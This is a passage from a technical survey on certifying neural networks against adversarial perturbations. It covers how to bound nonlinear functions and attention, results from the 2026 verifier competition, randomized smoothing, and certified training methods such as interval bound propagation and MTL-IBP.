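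The same goes for convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image. A convolution is multiplication by a matrix whose entries are mostly zero, with the others repeated. Singh and colleagues nevertheless note that the certifier of Weng and colleagues could not handle convolutional networks.

A few methods instead exclude ReLU. Li and colleagues list one, based on curvature, that works only if the activation has a nonzero second derivative.

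### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped functions with no straight pieces, so no finite number of splits makes the network linear. Linear bounds still work, because they need only one line below the curve and one above it between l and u. The right lines depend on where that range lies. Tanh bends upward to the left of zero and downward to the right, which gives three cases:

- If the range lies to the right of zero, the chord joining its ends is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound.
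- If it lies to the left of zero, the chord is the upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound.
- If it contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end and touches the curve somewhere to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero. If the range stops before the touching point, the chord replaces that line.

The touching point has no simple formula, so the certifier has to find it numerically. For a sum between −1 and 1, it lies at about 0.46, and the two lines, 0.816z + 0.055 and 0.816z − 0.055, form a band 0.109 high. The certifier can avoid the search by drawing a line through each end of the curve, giving both lines the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends, here 0.42. This is sound because the curve is nowhere flatter than that between the ends, but the band is 0.683 high, about six times as high as the first.

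The better tanh band has an area of 0.22, compared with 0.5 for the ReLU triangle over the same range, so tanh is not especially hard to bound. But splitting the range helps tanh less than ReLU. Cutting it at zero makes a ReLU exact but reduces the height of the tanh band only from 0.109 to 0.082. Cutting it into four equal parts reduces the height to at most 0.023, and further cuts keep shrinking the error without eliminating it. With enough splits, a verifier can prove a property that holds with a positive margin, but if the smallest margin in the ball is exactly zero, it may never decide whether the property holds.

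DeepPoly had rules for sigmoid, tanh and max pooling in 2019, so a tool that still rejects these functions lacks code, not theory.

### Attention multiplies two uncertain numbers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound because of an operation called attention. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a list of numbers. From each list it computes a query, a key and a value by ordinary matrix multiplication. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) writes the attention step as

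softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ gives every pair of tokens a score. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

A ReLU network multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights. In attention, a change to the input changes both the queries and the keys, so each score is a sum of products of two uncertain numbers. Suppose x lies between xₗ and xᵤ, and y between yₗ and yᵤ. Then (x − xₗ)(y − yₗ) and (xᵤ − x)(yᵤ − y) cannot be negative, and multiplying them out gives two linear lower bounds:

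- xy ≥ xₗy + yₗx − xₗyₗ
- xy ≥ xᵤy + yᵤx − xᵤyᵤ

For x between 0 and 2 and y between −1 and 1, the McCormick lower bounds on the product xy are −x and x + 2y − 2. At x = 1 and y = 0, both equal −1, but the true product is 0. No convex relaxation that treats this product separately can be tighter, because the McCormick upper and lower bounds together describe the smallest convex region containing the product's graph.

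The gap at the centre of the box is always a quarter of the product of the two widths, here 2 × 2/4 = 1. Splitting the range of x at 1 halves the largest gap. Errors also add up across the products in a score. If keys have 64 entries and every entry of the query and key has a range of width 0.5, the lower bound on the score can be too low by 64 × 0.0625/√64 = 0.5 at the centre, and the upper bound can be too high by the same amount.

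After softmax, the network multiplies again, this time the uncertain weights by the uncertain values.

### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax gives token i the weight exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sᵢ is its score. Suppose there are three tokens with values 0, 1 and 4, and each exponential lies between 1 and 2. Each weight then lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A certifier that bounds the weights separately gets a lower bound of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1 on the output. The output can't be that low, because the first token would need a weight of 0.6 for the weights to add up to 1, and its weight is at most 0.5.

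*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum for given score ranges and proves that it occurs with every score at one end of its range. This is because raising one token's score pulls the average towards that token's value, so the average moves in a single direction as the score changes. The average is smallest when tokens with low values have their highest scores and tokens with high values have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by value, the certifier only has to find where to switch between the two. In the example, the candidates are 5/3 (no token raised, or all of them), 5/4 (the first raised) and 6/5 (the first two raised), so the minimum is 1.2, not 1. With 64 tokens, the certifier checks 65 candidates instead of 2⁶⁴ combinations.

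Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better if it knows only the range of each score. The remaining losses arise because the ranges don't capture how the scores depend on each other, or that the scores and values depend on the same input.

Transformers also normalise their numbers between steps. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, uses a mean and spread fixed during training, so at run time it is a linear operation that certifiers can handle without losing precision. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, subtracts the mean of the current numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The certifier must therefore bound a square, a square root and a division by an uncertain number. With two numbers, the result is always 1 for the larger and −1 for the smaller. If an attacker can change which of two nearly equal numbers is larger, each output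 jumps between 1 and −1. In practice, designers add a small constant before dividing, which replaces the jump with a steep slope.

### Networks that are not a stack of layers

The linear-bound methods described earlier work backwards from the margin to the input. In a layered network, replacing one layer's neurons with their linear bounds leaves an expression in terms of the previous layer's neurons, so the program stores only one layer's coefficients at a time. A skip connection adds an earlier value to a later one, so the expression can involve several layers at once and one layer's coefficients are no longer enough.

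The small network can be rewritten with a skip connection, because ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x). With r = ReLU(−x), the margin becomes

m = 1 + x + r − h2.

The input x now reaches the output directly as well as through the hidden units. At input 0 and ε = 1.25, a program that can store only the hidden layer's coefficients must replace the direct x with its lowest value, −1.25. Its best bound on the margin is then −1.75, whereas the original form gave 0.25 with the best slope.

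The simplest case of this loss is x − x, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as independent and gives the range −2ε to 2ε. Products have the same problem. For x between −1 and 1, the McCormick bounds allow x · x to be −1 at x = 0, because they do not account for the two factors being equal. A separate rule for squares fixes this.

Skip connections are not mathematically difficult to handle. A user can carry x through the hidden layer with an extra unit, ReLU(x + 2) − 2, which equals x whenever x is at least −2. That unit stays active throughout the ball, so its relaxation is exact, and the result is an ordinary layered network. The network is larger, though, because every skipped layer needs such units.

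Recurrent networks apply the same small network at each step of a sequence and pass the result to the next step. For a sequence of fixed length, a certifier can unroll the steps into one deep network, but its approximation errors grow with each step. If the length has no limit, the certifier needs a range of states that each step maps into itself. For the rule "new state = ReLU(old state)/2 + input", with inputs between −ε and ε, a state that starts between −2ε and 2ε stays in that range. Finding a useful range is harder for real networks, many of which also multiply one uncertain number by another at each step.

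### Linear bounds on any computation graph

auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built, treats the network as a computation graph. Each node is one operation, such as an addition, a ReLU or a product, and arrows connect it to the nodes whose results it uses. The backward pass then works as follows.

1. Start with a coefficient of 1 on the output and 0 on every other node.
2. Pick a node whose users have all been dealt with, so that its coefficient is final.
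3. Replace the node by its linear bound, choosing the lower or upper line by the sign of the coefficient.
4. Add the resulting coefficients to those already stored at the nodes it reads from, and repeat until only the input remains.

On the rewritten small network at ε = 1.25, the first replacement gives x + r − h2 + 1. Replacing h2 by its upper line, 0.6x + 0.75, gives 0.4x + r + 0.25. Replacing r by the lower line −0.4x cancels the x term and leaves a bound of 0.25, the same as in the layered form. For x − x, the coefficients 1 and −1 are added at the same node and cancel.

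The pass is the same for every acyclic network except for step 3, which depends on the operation. To support a new operation, a developer adds one rule that bounds it with a line below and a line above. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, auto_LiRPA has rules for tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions and both kinds of pooling, and it supports residual, recurrent and transformer networks. However, having a rule does not guarantee that the bounds are tight enough to be useful.

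GenBaB extends branch and bound in α,β-CROWN to the same range of functions. It splits the input range of a nonlinear function and computes new bounding lines for each part, whereas ReLU branching separates the on and off cases. This narrows the band for tanh, as shown above, and the McCormick gap for a product. The verifier has to choose where to split as well as which function to split, because other functions have no equivalent of ReLU's corner at zero.

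### What the 2026 tools accept

Bright, a tool in the 2026 competition, supports fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, according to its developers. PyRAT's developers also list recurrent networks and transformers, along with sigmoid, softmax and rounding down. nnenum is built for ReLU networks and gained some support for residual connections this year. Agate, still an early version, cannot handle operations whose output size depends on the input.

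Such descriptions can be narrower than what a tool does. Bright solved 61% and 70% of the instances on two benchmarks of residual networks, which are convolutional ReLU networks with skip connections. Ladner and colleagues report these shares of instances solved, by proof or by counterexample:

| Benchmark | Type of network | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected, ReLU | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
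| VGG-16 | Convolutional, max pooling | 100% | 89% | 83% | – |
| TinyImageNet | Residual, ReLU | 89% | 89% | 55% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, ReLU | 80% | 79% | 60% | 61% |
| Power grid | ReLU, sigmoid, trigonometric | 99% | 96% | 58% | – |
| Image generation | Convolutional and transformer | 95% | 95% | 90% | – |
| Vision transformer | Attention, softmax | 62% | 56% | 35% | – |
| Traffic signs | Binarised | 80% | 49% | 2% | – |

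A dash means Bright has no result for the benchmark. The benchmarks also differ in input size, budget and time limit, so the rates do not measure the effect of the architecture alone. For example, the image-generation networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain transformers. But their properties vary only five input numbers, few enough for a verifier to split the input region.

The traffic-sign networks round their weights or activations to 1 or −1. No tool proved any property for them, so the 80% are all counterexamples. The other nine properties remain undecided, and some or all may hold.

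Benchmark designers also simplify networks to suit the tools, which makes the tools appear to support more architectures than they do. One benchmark's networks naturally have several parallel paths, but many tools accept only fully connected networks, so the designer stacked the paths into ordinary layers with many zero weights. Another benchmark was based on a database index in which a first network chooses which of several others to run. Its designers trained a single larger network instead, because this kind of switch was inconvenient or unsupported.

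Vibecheck suggests that software limits can be overcome quickly. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They entered it in every benchmark, and it came second overall. But its results on the vision transformers were well below those on ReLU networks, where the mathematics is easier.

### How far transformer certification has got

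The two vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. The designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. VGG-16, in the same competition, has 138 million parameters, although many of its properties allow only a few pixels to change. One transformer has two layers and cuts a CIFAR-10 image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Each has three attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run in parallel. The transformers classify 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. Their perturbation budget is 1/255, half the smallest budget usually used on CIFAR-10.

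Even at this size, α,β-CROWN failed to resolve 77 of the 200 properties within the 100 seconds allowed for each. The 62% it verified is not a certified accuracy, because the designers had removed both the images that fast linear bounds could certify and those with known adversarial examples. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties, and if they all hold, the 77 unresolved ones are all false refusals.

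ACT's claim to have proved all 200 would settle this if correct, but the earlier doubts about its soundness apply. Its published run times add to those doubts, because it took around a second per image, even on images where α,β-CROWN ran out of time. ACT could have a far better method, but the claim needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

The number of scores also grows with the square of the number of tokens. Each head in the larger of the two networks computes about 256 scores per layer, while a text of 1,000 tokens would require a million, so this method is still far from being able to verify a commercial language model.

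Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested their softmax bound on small attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that a CROWN-style verifier certified significantly more inputs with their bound than with existing softmax relaxations. It also matched or beat α-CROWN and branch and bound with a fraction of the computation. This suggests that transformers were hard to certify partly because earlier methods bounded softmax without considering how the rest of the network uses it.

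Another way to measure progress is to build networks whose robustness is known in advance. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) does this for attention. One of its constructions uses linear attention, which replaces the exponentials in softmax with a simpler nonnegative function. This construction ensures that, for each query, one key always has at least ρ times the total weight of all the others. That key therefore receives at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the total weight, or 90% when ρ = 9.

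The output is a weighted average, so it stays close to the dominant key's value. If no two values are more than D apart, the output lies within D/(1 + ρ) of that value, or D/10 in this case. A second construction, for ordinary softmax attention, keeps the order of the scores fixed and limits how far the output can move. The correct verdict on such an instance is always "proven", so researchers can count every refusal as a false one.

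### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does not need to bound each operation because it uses only the labels that the network gives to chosen inputs. It therefore works equally well for ReLU networks, transformers and models that an operator can reach only over the internet.

Sampling alone cannot certify an ordinary network, because the samples may miss a small region with a different label. Randomized smoothing therefore certifies a new classifier built from the original network F. The new classifier gives x the label that F is most likely to return when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of x.

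Let p be the probability that F gives the most common label. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps that label within an l2 radius of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of t and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The formula comes from the worst case, which is the network that loses its majority fastest as x moves, among all networks with the same p at x. That network has a flat boundary, with the winning label on one side and a single rival on the other. Moving x a distance t directly towards the boundary lowers the winning label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which reaches one half at t = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Any other network with the same p keeps its majority for at least that distance.

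The small network has this shape because it outputs A to the left of 2 and B to the right, so smoothing leaves its labels unchanged. At input 0 with σ = 1, the noisy input stays below 2 with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, and the formula gives a radius of 2, the true distance to the boundary. None of the deterministic methods that bound the whole ball at once certified this radius for the network as originally written.

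The formula is exact only for a flat boundary. Suppose a different network outputs A between −2 and 2 and B elsewhere. At input 0 with σ = 1, p falls to 95.4% and the certified radius to 1.69, although the smoothed classifier keeps the label A up to a distance of almost 2. The certifier uses only p, and a network with a flat boundary 1.69 away would have the same p, so it cannot certify a larger radius. Randomized smoothing is therefore incomplete even if p is known exactly.

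### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the certifier estimates it, usually in two stages. It first guesses the most common label from a small sample of perhaps 100 noisy copies, then counts how often that label appears in a fresh, much larger sample. Using the same sample for both would bias the count upwards.

The certifier uses this count to compute a lower confidence bound on p, which exceeds the true p with probability at most α, the failure probability, often set to 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the certifier substitutes it for p in the formula. Otherwise it abstains. For the small network at input 0, with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, the typical certified radius is 1.97 instead of 2. With 1,000 samples it is about 1.73.

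Li and colleagues call such methods probabilistic. The certifier refuses a non-robust input with probability at least 1 − α, so the result is not sound in the strict sense used so far. With α = 0.001, a set of 10,000 such inputs could produce ten false certificates on average. If an attacker can submit the same non-robust input 1,000 times, with new noise each time, the probability of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%.

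Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n samples get the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 this gives:

| Samples | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 4.83σ |

Taking a hundred times as many samples raises the cap by only about one σ. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the cap is about 1.9, so the certifier must refuse input 0 of the small network at ε = 1.95, although the input is robust at that ε.

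More noise raises the cap on the certified radius but makes images harder to recognise, and in practice this difficulty limits the radius more than the cap does. In the experiments by Ghiasi and colleagues described earlier, the average certified radius of unaltered CIFAR-10 images stayed below 0.8 even at σ = 1, where the cap for 100,000 samples would be 3.81. Developers therefore usually train the network on noisy images or first remove the noise with a second network.

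A certificate with 100,000 samples also takes 100,000 runs of the network. At 10,000 images per second, each input takes ten seconds, and certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes a billion runs. An operator who needs only the smoothed label, without a radius, can use far fewer samples.

Finally, the formula applies to l2 distance. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an l2 change of up to 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74. Using the formula to certify this budget with 100,000 samples requires σ to be at least 0.46 and F to give the same label to nearly every noisy copy.

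Despite these drawbacks, smoothing has given strong results on large images. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 budget of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by removing the noise with an image-generation model and passing the result to a standard classifier, without retraining either. The best deterministic figure given earlier for ImageNet, from the 1-Lipschitz network LipNeXt, is 41.2% at 36/255, a budget less than a third as large. The two results are not directly comparable, because the smoothed system used large pretrained models and its guarantee is statistical. But they show how much an operator can gain by accepting a small chance of a false certificate and a much longer wait for each answer.

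## Training networks so that the certifier succeeds

At the usual budgets, even a complete verifier refuses almost every image when the network was trained without certification in mind. Certified training computes a certifier's bound for each training image and adjusts the network's weights to raise that bound.

Training a network to withstand attacks is not enough for a certifier to succeed. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. At an l-infinity budget of 2/255, the network classified 73.3% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. But OVAL, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images with a limit of 600 seconds per image. A network of the same design trained for certification did slightly worse under attack (70.7%), yet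 OVAL certified 64.4% of the images. At 8/255, OVAL certified 0% of the images for the first network and 35.8% for the second.

The certifier fails because its bounds widen from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs and weights of magnitude 0.1, half of them negative. If each input can vary by r, the interval for the neuron's sum has a radius of 10r, and five such layers would widen the intervals by a factor of 100,000. If the inputs vary at random, their effects mostly cancel and the sum moves by only about r. An attacker can choose changes that all push one neuron's sum in the same direction, but the same changes won't do this for thousands of other neurons. Linear bounds track some of the cancellation, but they also loosen with depth as more neurons become unstable. The ordinary training loss has no term that discourages this growth.

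### A loss computed from intervals

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. For two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin of the correct class. Interval training, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces m with its interval lower bound over the ε-ball. For input 0 of the small network, with correct label A and ε = 1.25, the ordinary loss is 0.31. The true smallest margin over the ball, 0.75, would give a loss of 0.39. Interval training uses the lower bound of −0.5, which gives 0.97.

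One way to reduce that 0.97 is to lower a weight. Changing h2 from ReLU(2x − 1) to ReLU(1.5x − 1) raises the interval bound to 0.125, so intervals certify the input. But it also moves the decision boundary from 2 to 4, which changes the label of an input at 3 from B to A. Changing the constant from −1 to −1.6 instead raises the bound to 0.1 and moves the boundary only to 2.6, so the input at 3 keeps its label. Training has to find changes that certify inputs while preserving labels in this way, for tens of thousands of images at once.

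The interval loss also affects how the weights combine. When both hidden units are on, a change in x reaches the margin along two paths, with factors +1 and −2. The factors sum to −1, so the margin changes by the same amount as x, but interval propagation adds their absolute values and multiplies the radius by 3. Training can reduce this gap by shrinking the weights or by making the paths agree in sign. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites earlier work showing that interval training brings the propagated intervals closer to the true ranges, while training with other bounds does not.

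Neurons also become stable. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) observed that ReLUs became stable during training with a relaxation similar to intervals, whereas training with CROWN left a larger share unstable. IBP-R targets unstable neurons by adding a penalty of u·|l| for each one, where l and u are the ends of its range. The penalty is twice the area of the neuron's triangle. At ε = 1.25 it is 1.56 for h1 and 5.25 for h2, and it would be zero for a stable neuron. A neuron that is stable around each image can still be on for one image and off for another, so the network doesn't have to become linear.

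Starting with the full budget tends to fail. The intervals are so wide at first that the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink every weight until all images get the same scores. Developers therefore raise ε gradually from zero. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write the loss during this phase as

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss),

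where κ traditionally falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma makes 160 passes through the training images. The first uses the ordinary loss, the next 80 raise ε, and the rest use the full budget. Early interval training needed hundreds of passes for the increase alone. A 2021 method shortened it with smaller initial weights, batch normalisation and a penalty that keeps the bounds stable early on.

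### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations worked worse in training, even though they certify more images on any ordinary network. They trained MNIST networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds used to train it, at ε = 0.3.

| Bounds | Tightness | Loss has jumps | Highly sensitive | Certified, convolutional | Certified, fully connected |
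|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% | 57.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% | 64.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% | 57.3% |

The tightness score measures how many images each method certifies across a range of budgets on one network trained in the ordinary way. hBox uses intervals only for unstable neurons. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bound.

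With a perfect optimiser, training with one relaxation could not give worse results than training with another that is never tighter. For example, hBox is never looser than intervals, so it certifies at least as many images on the best network that intervals can certify, and the best network for hBox must do at least as well. If training with hBox gives worse results, the tighter bounds must be making that network harder to find.

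Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is that some losses are discontinuous. Suppose h1 = ReLU(x + w), where w is a trainable constant, and the score of class A is 1 + h1, at input 0 with ε = 1. If w is just below zero, CROWN uses slope 0 for the lower line and gets a lower bound of 1. If w is just above zero, it uses slope 1 and the bound drops to about 0, although the true minimum is 1 in both cases. Gradient descent uses only the gradient at the current point, which is zero when w is just below zero and so doesn't reflect the drop.

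The second is sensitivity. CROWN and zonotopes use the ratio u/(u − l) for each unstable neuron, and in deeper layers l and u themselves contain such ratios from earlier layers. As training moves the first layer's weights along a line, the final bound therefore varies as a ratio of polynomials, whereas an interval bound is piecewise linear. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the polynomials' degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case. Curves of this kind can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

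The table alone is weak evidence for this explanation because it has only five methods, and on the convolutional network CROWN, which has both faults, slightly beats DeepZ, which has one. Another experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately widened the intervals before each ReLU, either by a constant amount or by a smaller amount that jumped as the bounds changed. With a widening of up to 2, the constant version certified 73.4% of MNIST images. All the versions with jumps were tighter, but they did better only when jumps were rare. A version with few jumps certified 78.3%, while one with very frequent jumps certified 11.3%, roughly what a network would score by always answering "1".

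They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts the diagnosis but argues that training can overcome these problems by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the example with w, the averaged bound falls gradually as w approaches zero, so the gradient reflects the drop before training reaches it.

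How much the CROWN bound helps in training depends on the perturbation budget. Kaulen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a version of CROWN-IBP that can shift towards plain intervals during training. At 2/255, the best settings kept more of the CROWN bound until the end of training and reached 60.9% certified accuracy, compared with 56.0% for intervals alone. At 8/255, the best settings kept almost none of it.

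### Mixing an attack with intervals

A network's loss at the point an attack finds is never higher than its worst loss in the ball, and the interval loss is never lower. The method MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the two:

loss = (1 − α) · (attack loss) + α · (interval loss).

Setting α = 0 gives training on adversarial examples, and setting α = 1 gives interval training. The average may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. Proving that requires running a verifier on the trained network.

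The small network shows how α can change which of two networks has the lower training loss. Suppose the training inputs are 0 with label A and 3.5 with label B, at ε = 1.25. The small network is robust at both. With a perfect attack, its two attack losses add up to 0.96 and its interval losses to 3.32, so its mixed loss is 0.96 + 2.36α. A useless network that gives both classes equal scores everywhere has a mixed loss of 1.39 at every α, which is lower than the small network's when α is above 0.18. A third network, with margin 2 − x, gives the same labels as the small network and has exact intervals, so its loss is 0.96 at every α. Accuracy and certifiability therefore conflict here only if training fails to find the third network.

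SABR, another mixed method, computes intervals over a small box near the attack's result instead of over the whole ball. For input 0, the attack ends at x = 1.25. If the box is a fifth as wide as the ball, x runs from 0.75 to 1.25. The interval bound is then 1 + 0.75 − 1.5 = 0.25, which is between the true minimum of 0.75 and the interval bound over the whole ball, −0.5. A smaller box makes SABR more like attack training.

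A very small weight α on the interval loss can be enough. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses α = 0.004 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Too much interval loss lowers both ordinary and certified accuracy. When *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary accuracy rose as α fell, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

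### Learning from a robust teacher

A network trained on adversarial examples is more accurate than one trained for certification, and two papers from 2026 try to pass on that advantage. De Palma first trains such a network as a teacher, then trains a student of the same design with a mixed loss. An extra term in the loss penalises the squared distance between the student's last hidden layer and the teacher's. The method, CC-Dist, computes the student's side of this distance from the same mixture of attack and interval values. The averages over six training runs, with OVAL as the verifier, were:

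| Dataset and ε | No teacher: clean | No teacher: certified | Teacher: clean | Teacher: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Certified accuracy at 8/255 barely changed, and that gain is within the run-to-run variation.

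AD-CERT, the method introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities instead of its hidden layer. The student receives an attacked image and the teacher receives the clean one, while a separate interval loss keeps the student certifiable. When both methods were tested in the same setup, AD-CERT reached 65.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and CC-Dist reached 59.8%. But the settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist reached 64.4% in De Palma's own experiments, so most of the 5.4-point lead probably comes from the settings.

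### How much of the progress was tuning

Kaulen and colleagues suspected that such settings had distorted comparisons across the field. A paper usually reports one network per method, and the developer decides how much clean accuracy to give up for certified accuracy. They searched 300 settings for each method and kept the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on both measures. They then certified networks from the front with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

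The table compares their results with those of the two teacher methods. For the first four methods, it uses the listed setting with the highest certified accuracy. The AD-CERT results also come from α,β-CROWN. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
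| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP, which uses no teacher, certifies 2.5 points more than AD-CERT. Nobody has yet tuned the teacher methods as thoroughly, so they may have more to gain from further tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard-width competition network described earlier beats every method in the table, with 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that its designers trained it with CTRAIN, the library that Kaulen and colleagues also used.

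There has been almost no progress at 8/255. A 2021 interval method already certified 35.0%, and all the methods in the table lie within 1.5 points of each other. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise. SortNet, a 2022 network with a 1-Lipschitz design instead of ReLUs, has the best result for this budget in these papers, at 40.4%. Its advantage is limited to the larger budget, since it certifies only 56.9% at 2/255.

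All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues, like De Palma, chose settings by their results on the test images, as is usual in the field. When Kaulen and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for choosing settings, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of that drop.

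### The price in accuracy

Critics of certified training commonly object that it produces networks that are easy to certify but perform worse. The evidence supports this for clean accuracy, and the loss in accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. On unaltered images, AD-CERT's students score 0.2 points below their teachers on MNIST at ε = 0.1, 9.5 points below on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 19.9 points below at 8/255. At 8/255 the student is also less accurate under attack, at 36.7% against the teacher's 42.0%. An operator who trusts the attack to measure robustness and doesn't need a proof would choose the teacher.

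In return, false refusals nearly disappear. The AD-CERT student at 8/255 has 35.8% certified accuracy and 36.7% accuracy under attack, so a perfect certifier could raise certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the gap is two images in 10,000. Tighter certifiers can therefore do little for these networks, whose remaining weakness is their own accuracy.

Some of that weakness comes from how people train them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR was first reported to reach 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues later found a setting that gives 82.0% and 64.1%. Baader and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, allows for further gains in principle.

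The more recent methods also depend on slow verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with previously published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified them with CROWN alone, without branch and bound.

| Method | Clean | Certified by CROWN | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.4% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.3% | 54.0% | 57.8% |
| SABR | 79.7% | 46.3% | 64.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 50.1% | 68.8% |

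With a fast certifier, the two older methods have higher certified accuracy than MTL-IBP. CROWN fails to certify 18.7% of the test images that MTL-IBP still labels correctly under attack, compared with 4.3% for intervals. Branch and bound certifies most of these images, since the original MTL-IBP paper reported 63.2% certified accuracy with a complete verifier. But De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to check each input in a real-time system. An operator who wants certificates while the system runs may therefore have to choose between MTL-IBP's higher clean accuracy and the older methods' higher certified accuracy.

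Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a growing bottleneck for certified training and warn that better-trained networks are of limited use if nobody can verify them with a reasonable amount of computation. Shorter time limits help with offline scoring. Kaulen and colleagues got the same CIFAR-10 fronts with a limit of 100 seconds instead of 1,000. They describe the reduction in running time as more than tenfold, but their two totals fell from 1,311 hours to 208 and from 1,585 to 227, a factor of six to seven. They recommend that future work aim for networks that a verifier can certify with little computation, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

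## When computer arithmetic breaks soundness

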